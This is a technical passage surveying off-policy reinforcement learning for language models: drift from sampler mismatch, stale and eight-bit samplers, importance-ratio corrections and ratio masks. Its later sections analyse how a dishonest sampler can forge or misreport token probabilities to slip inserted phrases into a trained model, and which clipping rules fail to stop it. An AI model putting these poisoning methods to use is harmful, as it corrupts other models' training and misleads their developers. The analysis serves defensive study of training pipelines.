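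Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, separate this effect from learning. Fix the text up to some position, write $s = \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t)$ for the gradient of the next token's log-probability, and let $A$ be the advantage that the response ends up with. By the definition of covariance,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(A, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

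The covariance measures which tokens go with which rewards. The drift depends on the advantages only through their mean. Its direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] = \sum_v q_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v = -\nabla_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

so a positive mean advantage makes the update a step of imitation learning with the sampler as teacher, and a negative one makes it a step away from the sampler. If $q = p$, the sum equals $\nabla_\theta \sum_v p_v = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, and the drift vanishes.

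GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, but this removes the drift only for the group as a whole. After a correct first step, a right answer is more likely than average, so the mean advantage at the next position is positive; after a mistake, it is negative. As Marek and Ryabinin point out, the drift is therefore nonzero exactly where there is something to learn, and it affects all tokens at such a position, including those that don't affect the answer.

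An inserted phrase is an extreme case. Once a response has begun the phrase, the next token is always the same, so the reward can't vary with the choice of token and the covariance is zero. Inside the phrase, the push on the inserted token's logit is all drift and equals the mean advantage times $1-p$. If the phrase appears only in correct responses, that mean is positive and the policy learns the phrase. If every response in a group contains the phrase, the advantages cancel except for the effect of differences in length.

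Whether drift destabilises training depends on whether the sampler is fixed or keeps being updated. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown with a sampler whose weights they had slightly perturbed. When they generated all the responses in advance, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler received new weights after every step, those rewards gave the least stable training and group-centred advantages gave the most stable. They argue that the trainer can match a fixed sampler and then stops drifting, whereas a sampler that copies the trainer keeps its own error and moves ahead each time the trainer gets closer.

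When another model supplies foreign rollouts throughout the run, it acts as a fixed teacher, so the policy can move steadily toward it without the collapse that would alert an engineer. A stable loss curve is therefore not evidence that the policy has ignored the outside text.

The same paper shows how much mismatch training can tolerate when the gradient is uncorrected, as it is when the ratio is always one. On a 30-billion-parameter model, training was stable with a sampler that used eight-bit numbers and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler also stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens in four-bit numbers, training collapsed within 200 steps. The paper's remedy, score centering, subtracts $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ from each token's gradient. This removes the drift exactly but leaves the covariance under $q$. It requires the sampler's probabilities for the most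 likely tokens at every position, and the top 32 were enough in the settings tested.

### Which policy belongs in the denominator?

Marek and Ryabinin also found that PPO and DAPO survived a sampler that received new weights only every 64 steps, but collapsed when the sampler used eight-bit arithmetic. They suggest that clipping suits ratios caused by policy updates but not ratios caused by numerical error. Li and colleagues try to explain why the cause of a mismatch matters by splitting the mismatch into policy lag and numerical discrepancy.

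They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown for 40 steps. They ran each configuration three times, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. One sampler used eight-bit arithmetic, another kept the initial weights for all 40 steps, and a third did both. They measured each trained model's deviation as the KL divergence between it and a matching model trained on its own fresh rollouts, divided by the divergence between two such matching models trained independently. A deviation of 1 is therefore no worse than chance variation between runs.

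The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the smaller model at step 40, with deviation first and test accuracy second. The model started at 8.2% accuracy.

| Method | Eight-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on fresh rollouts | 1.0; 46.5% | 1.0; 46.5% | 1.0; 46.5% |
| Uncorrected policy gradient | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% | 107; 0.2% |
| PPO without the clip | 336; 0.0% | 534; 0.0% | – |
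| PPO, trainer's weights before the batch | 14.3; 26.2% | 699; 0.0% | – |
| Importance weights $p/q$, truncated at 2 | 0.74; 43.2% | 4.5; 20.9% | 3.9; 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.80; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% | 28.1; 18.4% |
| Importance weights with centering | 1.1; 46.0% | 2.1; 32.0% | 2.6; 30.5% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | 1.9; 31.7% | 2.2; 30.3% |

PPO made four updates per batch. With the eight-bit sampler, clipping reduced the deviation from 336 to about the level of a single uncorrected update. With the stale sampler, PPO deviated at least as far with clipping as without it. The ratio's denominator came from the trainer's weights just before the batch, so the ratio measured only the movement within those four updates and not the much larger gap between the trainer and the stale sampler.

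Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference explains why their PPO failed under staleness while Marek and Ryabinin's survived. This is plausible because Marek and Ryabinin divided by the sampler's logged probabilities, which put the lag inside the ratio. The choice of reference explains the eight-bit results less well. Li and colleagues say that the numerical discrepancy lay outside PPO's ratio, but it lay inside when the denominator was the sampler's logged probabilities. Their own test of a denominator based on the sampler's weights is also indirect, because they tested it as part of the discrepancy-lag correction, which adds centering and makes one update per batch instead of four.

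They traced the damage from staleness to a feedback loop. An outdated sampler biases the update, the biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, and the larger gap biases the next update more. Writing $\Delta_k$ for the accumulated weight change, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $g_k$ for the unbiased gradient, they approximate this as

$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta M)\,\Delta_k + \eta\, g_k,$$

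where the matrix $M$ describes the bias that a correction leaves behind. In directions where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the deviation feeds itself until the sampler gets new weights. To test this, they halved the learning rate. The runs followed the original curves when plotted against learning rate times steps, and the extra movement under score centering fitted a quadratic curve better than a straight line, as a loop would predict. Numerical discrepancy, by contrast, stayed near 0.02 in log-probability per token, so it biases every step by a similar amount and centering is enough.

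### When the weights become too uneven

Importance weighting can break this loop only while the weights are reasonably even. Li and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, the share of the batch that still counts after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q[\rho^2]}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the probability from the trainer's software at the sampler's weights. If 90% of the tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 10% a ratio of 5.5, the average ratio is one, as it should be, but the effective sample size is 0.31. A thousand tokens then carry about as much information as 310 equally weighted ones.

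On the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, this figure fell below one half at step 11, and training with importance weights began to deviate at the same step. By step 30 the deviation was 152, and accuracy ended at 0.5%, down from 33.4% before training. If the log-ratios had followed a bell curve, the figure would have fallen below one half at step 14. The actual distribution had a few very large ratios, which account for most of the reduction in effective sample size.

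The discrepancy-lag correction clips the ratio of the current policy to the sampler's weights, subtracts the drift that numerical discrepancy leaves, and refreshes the sampler's weights whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. On the same model it ended at 51.9%, against 57.6% for training on fresh rollouts. Importance weighting with the same refresh rule reduced the final deviation from 115 to 2.6, but one of its three runs collapsed and the average accuracy was 36.6%. These results support one half as a working threshold for this set-up, though Li and colleagues did not compare it with others.

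When the sampler did not receive fresh weights, two of the three runs of the full method fell below the model's initial accuracy, although the deviation measured on the sampler's text looked normal. The problem appeared only in text that the trained model wrote itself. In the collapsed runs, about 90% of the trained model's divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. Importance weights, clipping and centering act on the tokens in the batch, so they cannot correct behavior that the policy shows only in contexts the sampler never reaches. A team that trains on outside rollouts should therefore also examine what its own model writes.

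The experiments are short, use responses of at most 377 tokens, and exaggerate the staleness. A more realistic test, in which the sampler received weights after every step and lagged by 2.85 versions on average, gave the same ordering of methods. The uncorrected gradient ended at 0.0% accuracy, importance weighting at 52.9% and the new method at 55.9%, each in a single run. Deviation is an imperfect guide to performance. On an eight-billion-parameter model, again with one run each, score centering deviated 89 times as far as chance and reached 51.4%, but the new method deviated only 3.1 times as far as chance and reached 49.6%. The new method also took 113 seconds per step, compared with 53 for importance weighting, partly because the implementation makes a redundant pass.

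### One policy for the weight, another for the clip

Fu and colleagues faced the same choice of denominator in AReaL, where one response can contain segments from several versions of the model. Clipping around the policy that wrote the text, they argue, would hold the trainer close to old and inferior versions. Clipping around the trainer's recent weights alone would leave the staleness uncorrected. They therefore used decoupled PPO, an earlier method that gives each job its own policy:

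$$J = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t \frac{p_{\text{prox}}}{q}\,\min\big(u_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(u_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{p}{p_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The proximal policy $p_{\text{prox}}$ uses the trainer's weights from just before the update step, and the trainer recomputes its probabilities when the batch arrives. The clipped ratio $u_t$ therefore starts at one, as in the arrangement at the start of this section. Unlike that arrangement, this one multiplies the clipped term by a factor that compares the trainer with the policy that generated each token.

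AReaL tested ordinary and decoupled PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, varying the maximum age of the rollouts. Training on fresh rollouts scored 42.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With rollouts up to four versions old, ordinary PPO scored 23.3 and decoupled PPO 42.2. With rollouts up to eight versions old, the scores were 35.7 and 41.0. Ordinary PPO did better with the older data, which suggests that chance affected some runs. With no age limit, even decoupled PPO dropped to 36.9. Li and colleagues tested PPO without the factor $p_{\text{prox}}/q$, so its failure on stale rollouts is not evidence against AReaL's method.

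For foreign text, that factor restores the difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, which recomputing the denominator removes from the ratio. The table shows the weight of a rewarded token at the first update when the sampler gave it probability 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.0005.

| Denominator | An old version of the model wrote it | Another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler's probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
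| Sampler's claimed weights, run by the trainer | about 0.001 | about 1 |
| Trainer's weights before the batch | 1 | 1 |
| Decoupled PPO, both factors together | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The ratio is about 1 when a supplier claims to run a recent checkpoint but uses a different model. The trainer computes the denominator with the claimed checkpoint, which assigns the text about the same low probability as the current policy does. This corrects for lag when the rollouts did come from that checkpoint, but it doesn't detect that another model wrote them.

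Decoupled PPO also changes the treatment of tokens to which the trainer assigns a higher probability than the sampler did. If $p_{\text{prox}}/q = 5$ and the advantage is positive, ordinary PPO with the sampler's probability in the denominator gives the token no gradient. Under the decoupled objective, $u_t$ is one, the clip is inactive, and the token gets a weight of 5. Both entries of 0.001 in the last row depend on $q$ being the sampler's true probability, which Fu and colleagues could assume because they ran every sampler themselves.

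### When the old weights are gone

Separating lag from numerical discrepancy requires the trainer's probabilities under the weights the sampler used. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that asynchronous systems have often discarded those weights by the time a response arrives, especially if the response was generated by several versions of the policy. According to the paper, the training systems verl, ROLL and slime leave this problem unresolved. Systems commonly substitute a policy that is still available. The product of the two ratios stays correct, but neither ratio measures what it is meant to, so a threshold for numerical error also reacts to lag, and a threshold for lag also reacts to numerical error.

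Some methods construct the missing probability by interpolating between the sampler's and the trainer's. Guan and colleagues prove that this adds no information. If $r = p/q$ is the total ratio and the interpolation gives the sampler's log-probability a weight of $\alpha$, the two factors are $r^{1-\alpha}$ and $r^{\alpha}$. For example, a foreign token with a total ratio of 0.001 and $\alpha = 0.5$ gets two factors of about 0.03. Limits on the two factors are therefore both limits on $r$, and the interpolation only changes the values of $r$ at which they take effect.

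The trainer can recover the exact probabilities in three ways. It can store old weights and reload them, which for a 30-billion-parameter model took 76 gigabytes of memory and 150 extra seconds in Guan and colleagues' measurements. It can dedicate a separate copy of the model to the task, which took 6.8% less time under one division of the hardware and 7.2% more under another. Or it can interrupt the samplers before each update and compute the probabilities while the old weights are still loaded, but this causes idle time.

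A running average of recent trainer weights can stand in for the exact old weights and takes fewer resources. Guan and colleagues reset this average to the current weights when fewer than 90% of tokens stay within the limits. They compared the options on tool-using tasks with rollouts at most three versions old. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average success rate on one set of tasks was 18.3% with whatever reference was available, 33.4% with the running average and 34.6% with the exact old weights. On another set, the rates were 44.8%, 45% and 45%, so the benefit of using the right reference varies greatly between tasks.

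All three exact methods assume that the trainer once had the weights that generated the text. If another model or an editor wrote it, the trainer has no old checkpoint to reload and can get $q$ only from the supplier.

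## Does the ratio filter foreign rollouts if the sampler reports its own probabilities?

A sampler has to compute a probability for every token it draws, so it can send those probabilities along with the text with very little overhead. The trainer can then use them as $q$, the denominator of the importance ratio, even if it has no access to the model that wrote the text. How much foreign text the ratio filters out depends on how much that model differs from the one being trained and on whether the reported probabilities are correct.

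### What a true report filters

Suppose another model gave a token probability 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.001. The ratio is about 0.0011, so in a rewarded response the token contributes very little to the update. If the other model gave the token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes as usual. Most tokens from a similar model have ratios near one, so the ratio filters out little of its text.

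Averaging over the sampler's draws shows how much gets through at one position. In a rewarded response, PPO's clip removes tokens with ratios above $1+\varepsilon$, and the others get a weight of $p_v/q_v$, so the average weight is

$$\sum_{v:\,p_v \le (1+\varepsilon)q_v} q_v\,\frac{p_v}{q_v} \;=\; \sum_{v:\,p_v \le (1+\varepsilon)q_v} p_v .$$

Suppose the sampler gives "Hence" a probability of 0.9 and "So" 0.1, while the policy gives them 0.001 and 0.999. "Hence" gets a weight of 0.0011, and the clip removes "So" because its ratio is about 10, which leaves an average weight of 0.001. If the sampler's probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45 and the policy's are both 0.5, both ratios lie within the clipping range and the average weight is 1.

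In a punished response, "Hence" gets no gradient. "So" is drawn one time in ten and then has a weight of about 10, unless the trainer also bounds ratios for negative advantages. The average weight is 0.999, so a foreign response with a wrong answer has its full effect on average, all of it on the word the policy prefers.

For rewarded tokens, a true report slows learning but may not stop it, because the ratio rises along with the token's probability. Take a token that starts at 0.001, appears in the same context in every batch with an advantage of one, and changes only through its own logit. With small steps and a learning rate $\eta$, the number of updates it needs to reach 0.5 is about

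$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\int_{0.001}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{w(p)\,p\,(1-p)^2},$$

where $w(p)$ is the token's weight. The integral is about 7.9 for a weight of one and about 912 for the true ratio $p/0.9$, so the true report makes learning the token take about 115 times as long.

The clip can also stop the rise in a token's probability. A fixed sampler's probabilities don't change when the trainer updates the policy, so a token that the sampler gave a probability of 0.4 loses its gradient once the policy gives it more than 0.48. If the sampler gave the token more than about 0.83, the limit is above one, so the policy can't reach it.

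### Researchers who wanted the foreign text to count

Some researchers want a policy to learn from another model's text, which the filter hinders. Their changes to the objective give some idea of how strong the filter is.

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on groups of eight solutions to a mathematics problem, seven written by the model itself and one by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They kept only R1 solutions that a checker had found correct. Their method, LUFFY, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so if all seven of the model's own solutions fail, R1's has an advantage of 0.875 and the others −0.125 each. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. Foreign text therefore affects training most on problems the model cannot solve. On a set of harder problems, an eight-billion-parameter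 model that trained only on its own attempts ended up with no reward, but the same model improved steadily when R1's solutions were included.

LUFFY sets all of R1's token probabilities to 1 instead of using the real ones. This avoids having to compute them. It also avoids the problem that the two models may split the same text into different tokens, which would leave no matching probabilities to form a ratio from. With a denominator of 1, the ratio is the current policy's probability for the token. Because no real probability exceeds 1, no token gets more weight than it would with R1's real probabilities. The difference is negligible for tokens to which R1 gave a probability near 1, but for a token to which both models give 0.3, the true ratio is 1 and LUFFY's is 0.3.

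In this form the ratio did filter foreign tokens. Yan and colleagues found that training reinforced those that were already likely under the policy, but not improbable ones that might have carried new reasoning. Scores rose quickly, then levelled off, and the model's outputs lost variety faster than in training without R1. The denominator of 1 may have contributed to this loss of variety. When teacher and policy have the same distribution and the advantage is 1, the average push on a token's logit is $p_v(p_v - \sum_u p_u^2)$. For a choice between tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, this comes to +0.084 and −0.084, so the more likely token gains even though the two distributions are identical. With the teacher's true probabilities in the denominator, both pushes would be zero.

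To make improbable tokens count for more, Yan and colleagues replaced the ratio $r$ with $f(r) = r/(r+\gamma)$, where $\gamma = 0.1$. Since $r = p$ here, the weight on the gradient of $\log p$ becomes

$$w = f'(p)\,p = \frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}.$$

The weight peaks at one quarter for tokens with probability $\gamma$. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes a foreign token's logit when the advantage is 1.

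| Policy's probability for the token | Ratio always one | LUFFY without $f$ | LUFFY with $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The change multiplies the rarest token's gradient weight by about ten and divides the most common token's by ten, so the two are nearly equal. The rarest token's weight is still only a hundredth of what it would be with a ratio of one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the coefficient as $f'(p)A$, omitting the factor $p$ needed when the coefficient multiplies the gradient of $\log p$. That version would give the rarest token a weight of 9.8 instead of 0.0098.

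LUFFY also omits the clip for R1's tokens, but the clip would not have removed any of their gradients, because their ratios cannot exceed one and their advantages are never negative. The clip did affect the policy's own rollouts, and Yan and colleagues saw more clipping when R1's solutions were included. Each batch supplied two updates, so a plausible reason is that the foreign text moved the policy so far in the first update that many of its own tokens were out of range by the second. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks show the effect of each change.

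| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Own rollouts only | 45.5 |
| Own rollouts only, with $f$ | 42.0 |
| Own rollouts only, without the clip | 44.9 |
| With R1's solutions, neither change | 44.4 |
| With R1's solutions and $f$ | 47.8 |
| With R1's solutions and $f$, without the clip | 50.1 |

R1's solutions did not help until Yan and colleagues weakened the ratio's effect on rare tokens, and removing the clip helped further. Neither change helped without R1's solutions. The paper's significance test resamples benchmark results, so it does not measure how much the average scores would vary between training runs.

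With both changes, a great deal of R1's wording came through. Yan and colleagues compared the trained models' outputs with R1's on 1,000 held-out samples, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Training on own rollouts scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8, and direct imitation of R1's solutions 57.5. One foreign solution in eight was enough to take the model about three quarters of the way from its own wording to that of a straightforward imitator. (R1's solutions were longer than the model's early ones, so they made up more than an eighth of the tokens.)

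The best setting for $\gamma$ seems fairly robust. Yan and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.5 and got the best results with 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced LUFFY to compare it with another method and also settled on 0.1, after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

### Doing without the ratio

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, added much less foreign text and did not use an importance ratio for it. In their method, MInTRL, the policy writes a mathematics solution in chunks of 512 tokens. A second model reviews up to four chunks, and if it finds a mistake, it replaces the text from that step onward with at most 64 tokens of its own. The policy then continues from there. Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO would need ratios for such mixed text and that the ratios would become unstable as they accumulate over a response. Instead they minimise

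$$\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - A\right)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the policy before the update. No sampler probability appears in this loss. At the first step the two policies are equal, so every token counts equally whoever wrote it, just as with a ratio of one. The gradient vanishes once the response's log-probability has risen by $A/\beta$, and for a very improbable insertion that rise may still leave it improbable.

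In a second version, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced $\log p_t$ with a constant for every inserted token, which removes the penalty for raising a very unlikely token's probability to an ordinary level. On mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.45 with the constant, 29.62 without it and 17.74 with plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak policy gives useful insertions extremely low probabilities, so tying the insertions to the policy hinders learning. When they trained a stronger model, which corrected itself with the help of extra information, the constant did worse, at 48.47 against 52.29. All these scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for every method.

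The constant can make training reinforce a response that should be filtered out. Suppose the constant is −1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and a response contains one inserted token with probability 0.001. The term in brackets starts at about $-0.59 - A$. This is negative even when the advantage $A$ is −0.5, so reducing the loss makes the wrong response more probable.

A few insertions changed how the model wrote. The share of answers to programming problems with words such as "wait", "actually" and "maybe" in the first 512 words was 55 to 84 percentage points higher for the 1.7-billion-parameter model than for the GRPO model. Some of the insertions contained words of this kind. Accuracy was highest when about 2–4% of the tokens were foreign, and with too many foreign tokens it fell below the accuracy of training without any.

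These results do not show that removing the ratio was necessary. Chen and colleagues also tested MENTOR, an earlier method that inserts expert guidance into rollouts and trains on them with a GRPO-style objective. On mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored only 26.01 with MENTOR, but a four-billion-parameter model scored 55.35, close to MInTRL's 55.73 with the constant.

Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, kept GRPO and its clip but ignored the sampler's probabilities. In SAPO, their system at Gensyn, each machine trains its own model and shares its rollouts as plain text. A machine that receives a rollout computes the token probabilities as if its own policy had written it, "regardless of how unlikely". The ratio therefore starts at one, and the clip (0.8 to 1.28) can only limit movement after that. They used no KL penalty.

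Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a half-billion-parameter model on reasoning puzzles for 2,000 rounds. When half of each model's training data came from the others, the total reward was 1,093, against 562 without sharing. When three quarters came from the others, it was 946, with strong swings as the models learned and then forgot. They attribute the swings partly to good models training on the answers of worse ones. The comparison overstates the benefit of foreign text itself, because the sharing models discarded outside groups whose answers all scored the same, which the models without sharing could not do.

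The spread of answer formats is better evidence about filtering. Amico and colleagues began with a separate reward for correct formatting but soon dropped it, because all the models picked up the right format almost at once. Learning the format was useful because it helped answers earn their reward, but the ratio would not have stopped a useless habit in the same answers from spreading too.

The eight models started identical, so the ratios might have been fairly close to one even with honest reports. Amico and colleagues did mix different models in a public trial with thousands of participants. In that trial, a half-billion-parameter model did better with sharing after about 175 rounds, while a newer, stronger model did about equally well with or without it.

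LUFFY fixed the denominator at 1, MInTRL dropped the ratio, and SAPO recomputed the denominator. None of them trained GRPO on another model's text with that model's real probabilities, so the evidence that using those probabilities would filter such text is indirect. The best evidence is LUFFY's result without $f$, because a denominator of 1 is nearly correct for tokens to which R1 assigned a probability close to 1.

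### Turning the sampler's tokens into the policy's own

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, do use the sampler's probabilities. Their method, SIS, relies on rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. At each position they find $M$, the largest ratio of any token in the vocabulary, and accept the sampled token with probability $r/M$. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution exactly, so they get a weight of one, while rejected tokens keep their ratio. The average weight of a token with ratio $r$ is

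$$\frac{r}{M}\cdot 1 + \Big(1-\frac{r}{M}\Big)\,r \;=\; r\Big(1+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

$M$ is at least one, so a token with a tiny ratio gets at most twice its usual weight. The exact test would therefore filter out improbable foreign text almost as strongly as the plain ratio does.

To save computation, Li, Li and colleagues search for $M$ only among the sampler's most probable tokens, usually the top ten. This is accurate when the sampler is a slightly older version of the policy, the case they studied, because both models give high probability to the same tokens. It can fail when the sampler is a very different model. Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.9, the policy gives it 0.001, and the sampler's other nine top tokens have even lower ratios. The largest ratio in the list is then 0.0011, so the token passes the test with certainty and its weight rises from 0.0011 to 1. Requiring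 $M$ to be at least 1 would prevent this, but the formula for the shortened search sets no lower limit.

With rollouts from recent versions of the policy, adding the method to GRPO raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.05 to 52.59, while fixing every weight at one lowered it to 47.26.

Li, Li and colleagues also combined SIS with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that gives a whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. A short foreign passage barely changes this mean. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token response have a ratio of 0.001 and the rest have a ratio of one, the mean is 0.93. In a rewarded response, each of the ten tokens has a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.001, even though every reported probability is true.

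### What a false report can do

The ratio filters foreign rollouts only if the sampler reports the probabilities with which it actually generated the text, and the ratio provides no way to check this. Anyone with the published weights can compute the current policy's probability for any text in a single forward pass. Someone who inserts "All hail to the thief" into a solution, as Blagoev and colleagues did, can therefore report the published model's probabilities for the edited text, however small they are. The trainer computes nearly the same numbers, so every ratio is near one. If the published weights are a few updates old, the remaining difference looks like ordinary policy lag.

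A ratio near one therefore shows only that the trainer and the supplier assign the text similar probabilities, not that anyone sampled it. A forger can score the text with the trainer's own software, so the agreement may even be closer than for an honest sampler. Any sign of forgery is in the tokens themselves. A model that samples from the policy picks a token with probability 0.001 only about once in a thousand such chances, so a check can compare how often unlikely tokens appear with how often sampling would produce them.

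Fanucci and El Hassani call a reported $q$ an "attack surface" because it sets the weight of the sampler's own tokens. If $\tilde q$ is the reported probability, the ratio is $p/\tilde q$, so a sampler that knows $p$ can choose the ratio. For the token whose true probability is 0.9 under the sampler and 0.001 under the policy, reporting 0.001 raises the weight from 0.0011 to 1. Reporting 0.00084 raises it to 1.19, just inside PPO's usual clipping range. If the token's advantage is positive, reporting anything below about 0.00083 removes its gradient, so the clip does limit the effect of misreporting, but only after the weight has grown about a thousandfold.

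That limit does not apply when the advantage is negative. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.6 to a sound reasoning step. A hostile sampler can put the step in a solution with a wrong answer and report its probability as 0.006. The ratio is then 100, so plain PPO pushes the policy away from the step with 100 times the usual weight. The table shows the largest weight a sampler can obtain at the first update on a batch by understating its probabilities.

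| Rule | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.2 | no limit |
| Two-sided clip, $\delta = 4$ | 1.2 | 4 |
| Importance weights truncated at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CISPO, range 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decoupled PPO without a cap on $p_{\text{prox}}/q$ | no limit | no limit |

The sampler can also benefit from overstating its probabilities. If it reports a probability of 1 for every token in a wrong solution, PPO removes the gradient of each token to which the policy gives a probability below 0.8, so those tokens go uncorrected. To exploit both overstating and understating, the sampler needs the sign of each advantage, which is easy to work out when it writes a whole group of answers to a mathematics problem and can check them itself.

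A trainer could reject any reported probability lower than the one it computes for the token with the published weights. This would stop most inflated ratios, since the denominator could no longer be much smaller than the numerator. But a sampler could still report exactly the published model's probability for text that came from somewhere else.

Corrections that use more of the sampler's distribution also give it more to falsify. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering subtracts the average gradient under $q$, which requires reported probabilities for many tokens at each position. Without importance weights, the push on the logit of token $v$ is

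$$A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y_t = v] - \tilde q_v\big),$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the sampler wrote $v$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sampler wrote some other token, reports $\tilde q_v = 0.9$, and submits a response with an advantage of −1. The push on $v$ is then +0.9. A sampler can thus teach the policy a token that appears nowhere in the text it sends, and someone reading the rollout would find nothing wrong with it. Marek and Ryabinin designed the method for samplers that report honestly, and there the formula does what it should.

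### What it costs to ignore the report

The trainer can ignore the probabilities the sampler reports and compute the denominator itself. If it uses its own latest weights, the ratio is one at the first update and the drift toward the sampler remains. Fanucci and El Hassani tested this with a two-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using sampler weights that were four steps old and had random noise added. At the higher of two learning rates, both uncorrected runs collapsed, at steps 41 and 44. Two runs that used the sampler's true probabilities for masking and score centering stayed stable, with final rewards of 0.84 and 0.82. At the lower learning rate, the uncorrected run did not collapse until step 184.

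Fanucci and El Hassani saw no harm from ignoring the sampler's reported probabilities when the mismatch was more ordinary. They replaced the noisy sampler with one that used eight-bit arithmetic and again lagged by four steps. Uncorrected training ran for 120 steps without collapsing and reached a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the method they propose. They run a network that uses their method, so they had no incentive to find this. They caution that uncorrected runs can look best shortly before failing.

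The trainer can instead correct for lag by running the checkpoint that the sampler used, but on an open network it may be unable to identify that checkpoint. Fanucci and El Hassani's network accepted rollouts up to 16 checkpoints old, so testing every possible checkpoint would take 17 passes over each response instead of one.

Even with the right checkpoint, the trainer could not reproduce the sampler's exact probabilities without the same hardware, software and precision. In the first 131 updates on that network, about 77% of the training tokens came from samplers that had not declared their hardware. Even on the same card, only 67 of 128 regenerations of a single response were identical. For an honest sampler, the remaining error per token is usually small, though it biases every update. If the text came from another model, the ratio is again close to one, so it no longer filters that text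 out.

LUFFY sets the ratio's denominator to 1, and a trainer could do the same for every rollout to avoid relying on the sampler's reports. The trainer can compute $p$ itself, and $p/1$ can never exceed the true ratio, so a false report could not inflate a token's weight. An improbable inserted phrase would be filtered out whatever probability the sampler reported. Yan and colleagues did not propose this as a defence, and they used it for only one response in eight. Applied to every rollout, it would give a genuinely sampled token with probability 0.3 less than a third of its proper weight, and it would push the policy toward its likeliest tokens even when the rewards carried no information. It also would not keep a phrase out permanently. By the same calculation as before, a token that starts at 0.001 and appears in every batch would need about 128 times as many updates to reach 0.5 as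 it would with a ratio of one.

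## How well do ratio masks work when every sampler is honest?

Most teams run their own samplers, so the probabilities they log are true. Training still became unstable when teams began using different software for generation and training, because the two programs compute different probabilities for some tokens even with identical weights. Since 2025, engineers have added explicit filters that down-weight or discard tokens and responses with unusual ratios. They designed these filters for numerical noise, but the filters might also catch a stranger's text if the stranger reports true probabilities.

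### The rules and their thresholds

Most of these filters act on one factor of the importance ratio:

$$k_t = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability for the token just before it updates on the batch, so $k_t$ is the factor by which decoupled PPO multiplies the clipped term.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps $k_t$ and keeps the token. Masked importance sampling gives the token zero weight if $k_t$ exceeds an upper bound, and IcePop also masks tokens whose $k_t$ falls below a lower bound. Sequence-level versions test the whole response at once, using either the product of its ratios, $K = \prod_t k_t$, or their geometric mean, $K^{1/n}$ for $n$ tokens.

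| Rule | Weight on each token | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | $\min(k_t, C)$ | $C = 2$ |
| IcePop | $k_t$ if $\alpha \le k_t \le \beta$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 and 5 |
| KPop | $k_t$ if the KL divergence for "this token or any other" is at most $\varphi$ in both directions, otherwise 0 | $\varphi = 2$ |
| Sequence TIS | $\min(K, C)$ | $C = 2$ |
| Sequence mask, product | $K$ if $\alpha \le K \le \beta$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 and 2 |
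| Sequence mask, geometric mean | $k_t$ if $\alpha \le K^{1/n} \le \beta$, otherwise 0 | 0.999 and 1.002 |

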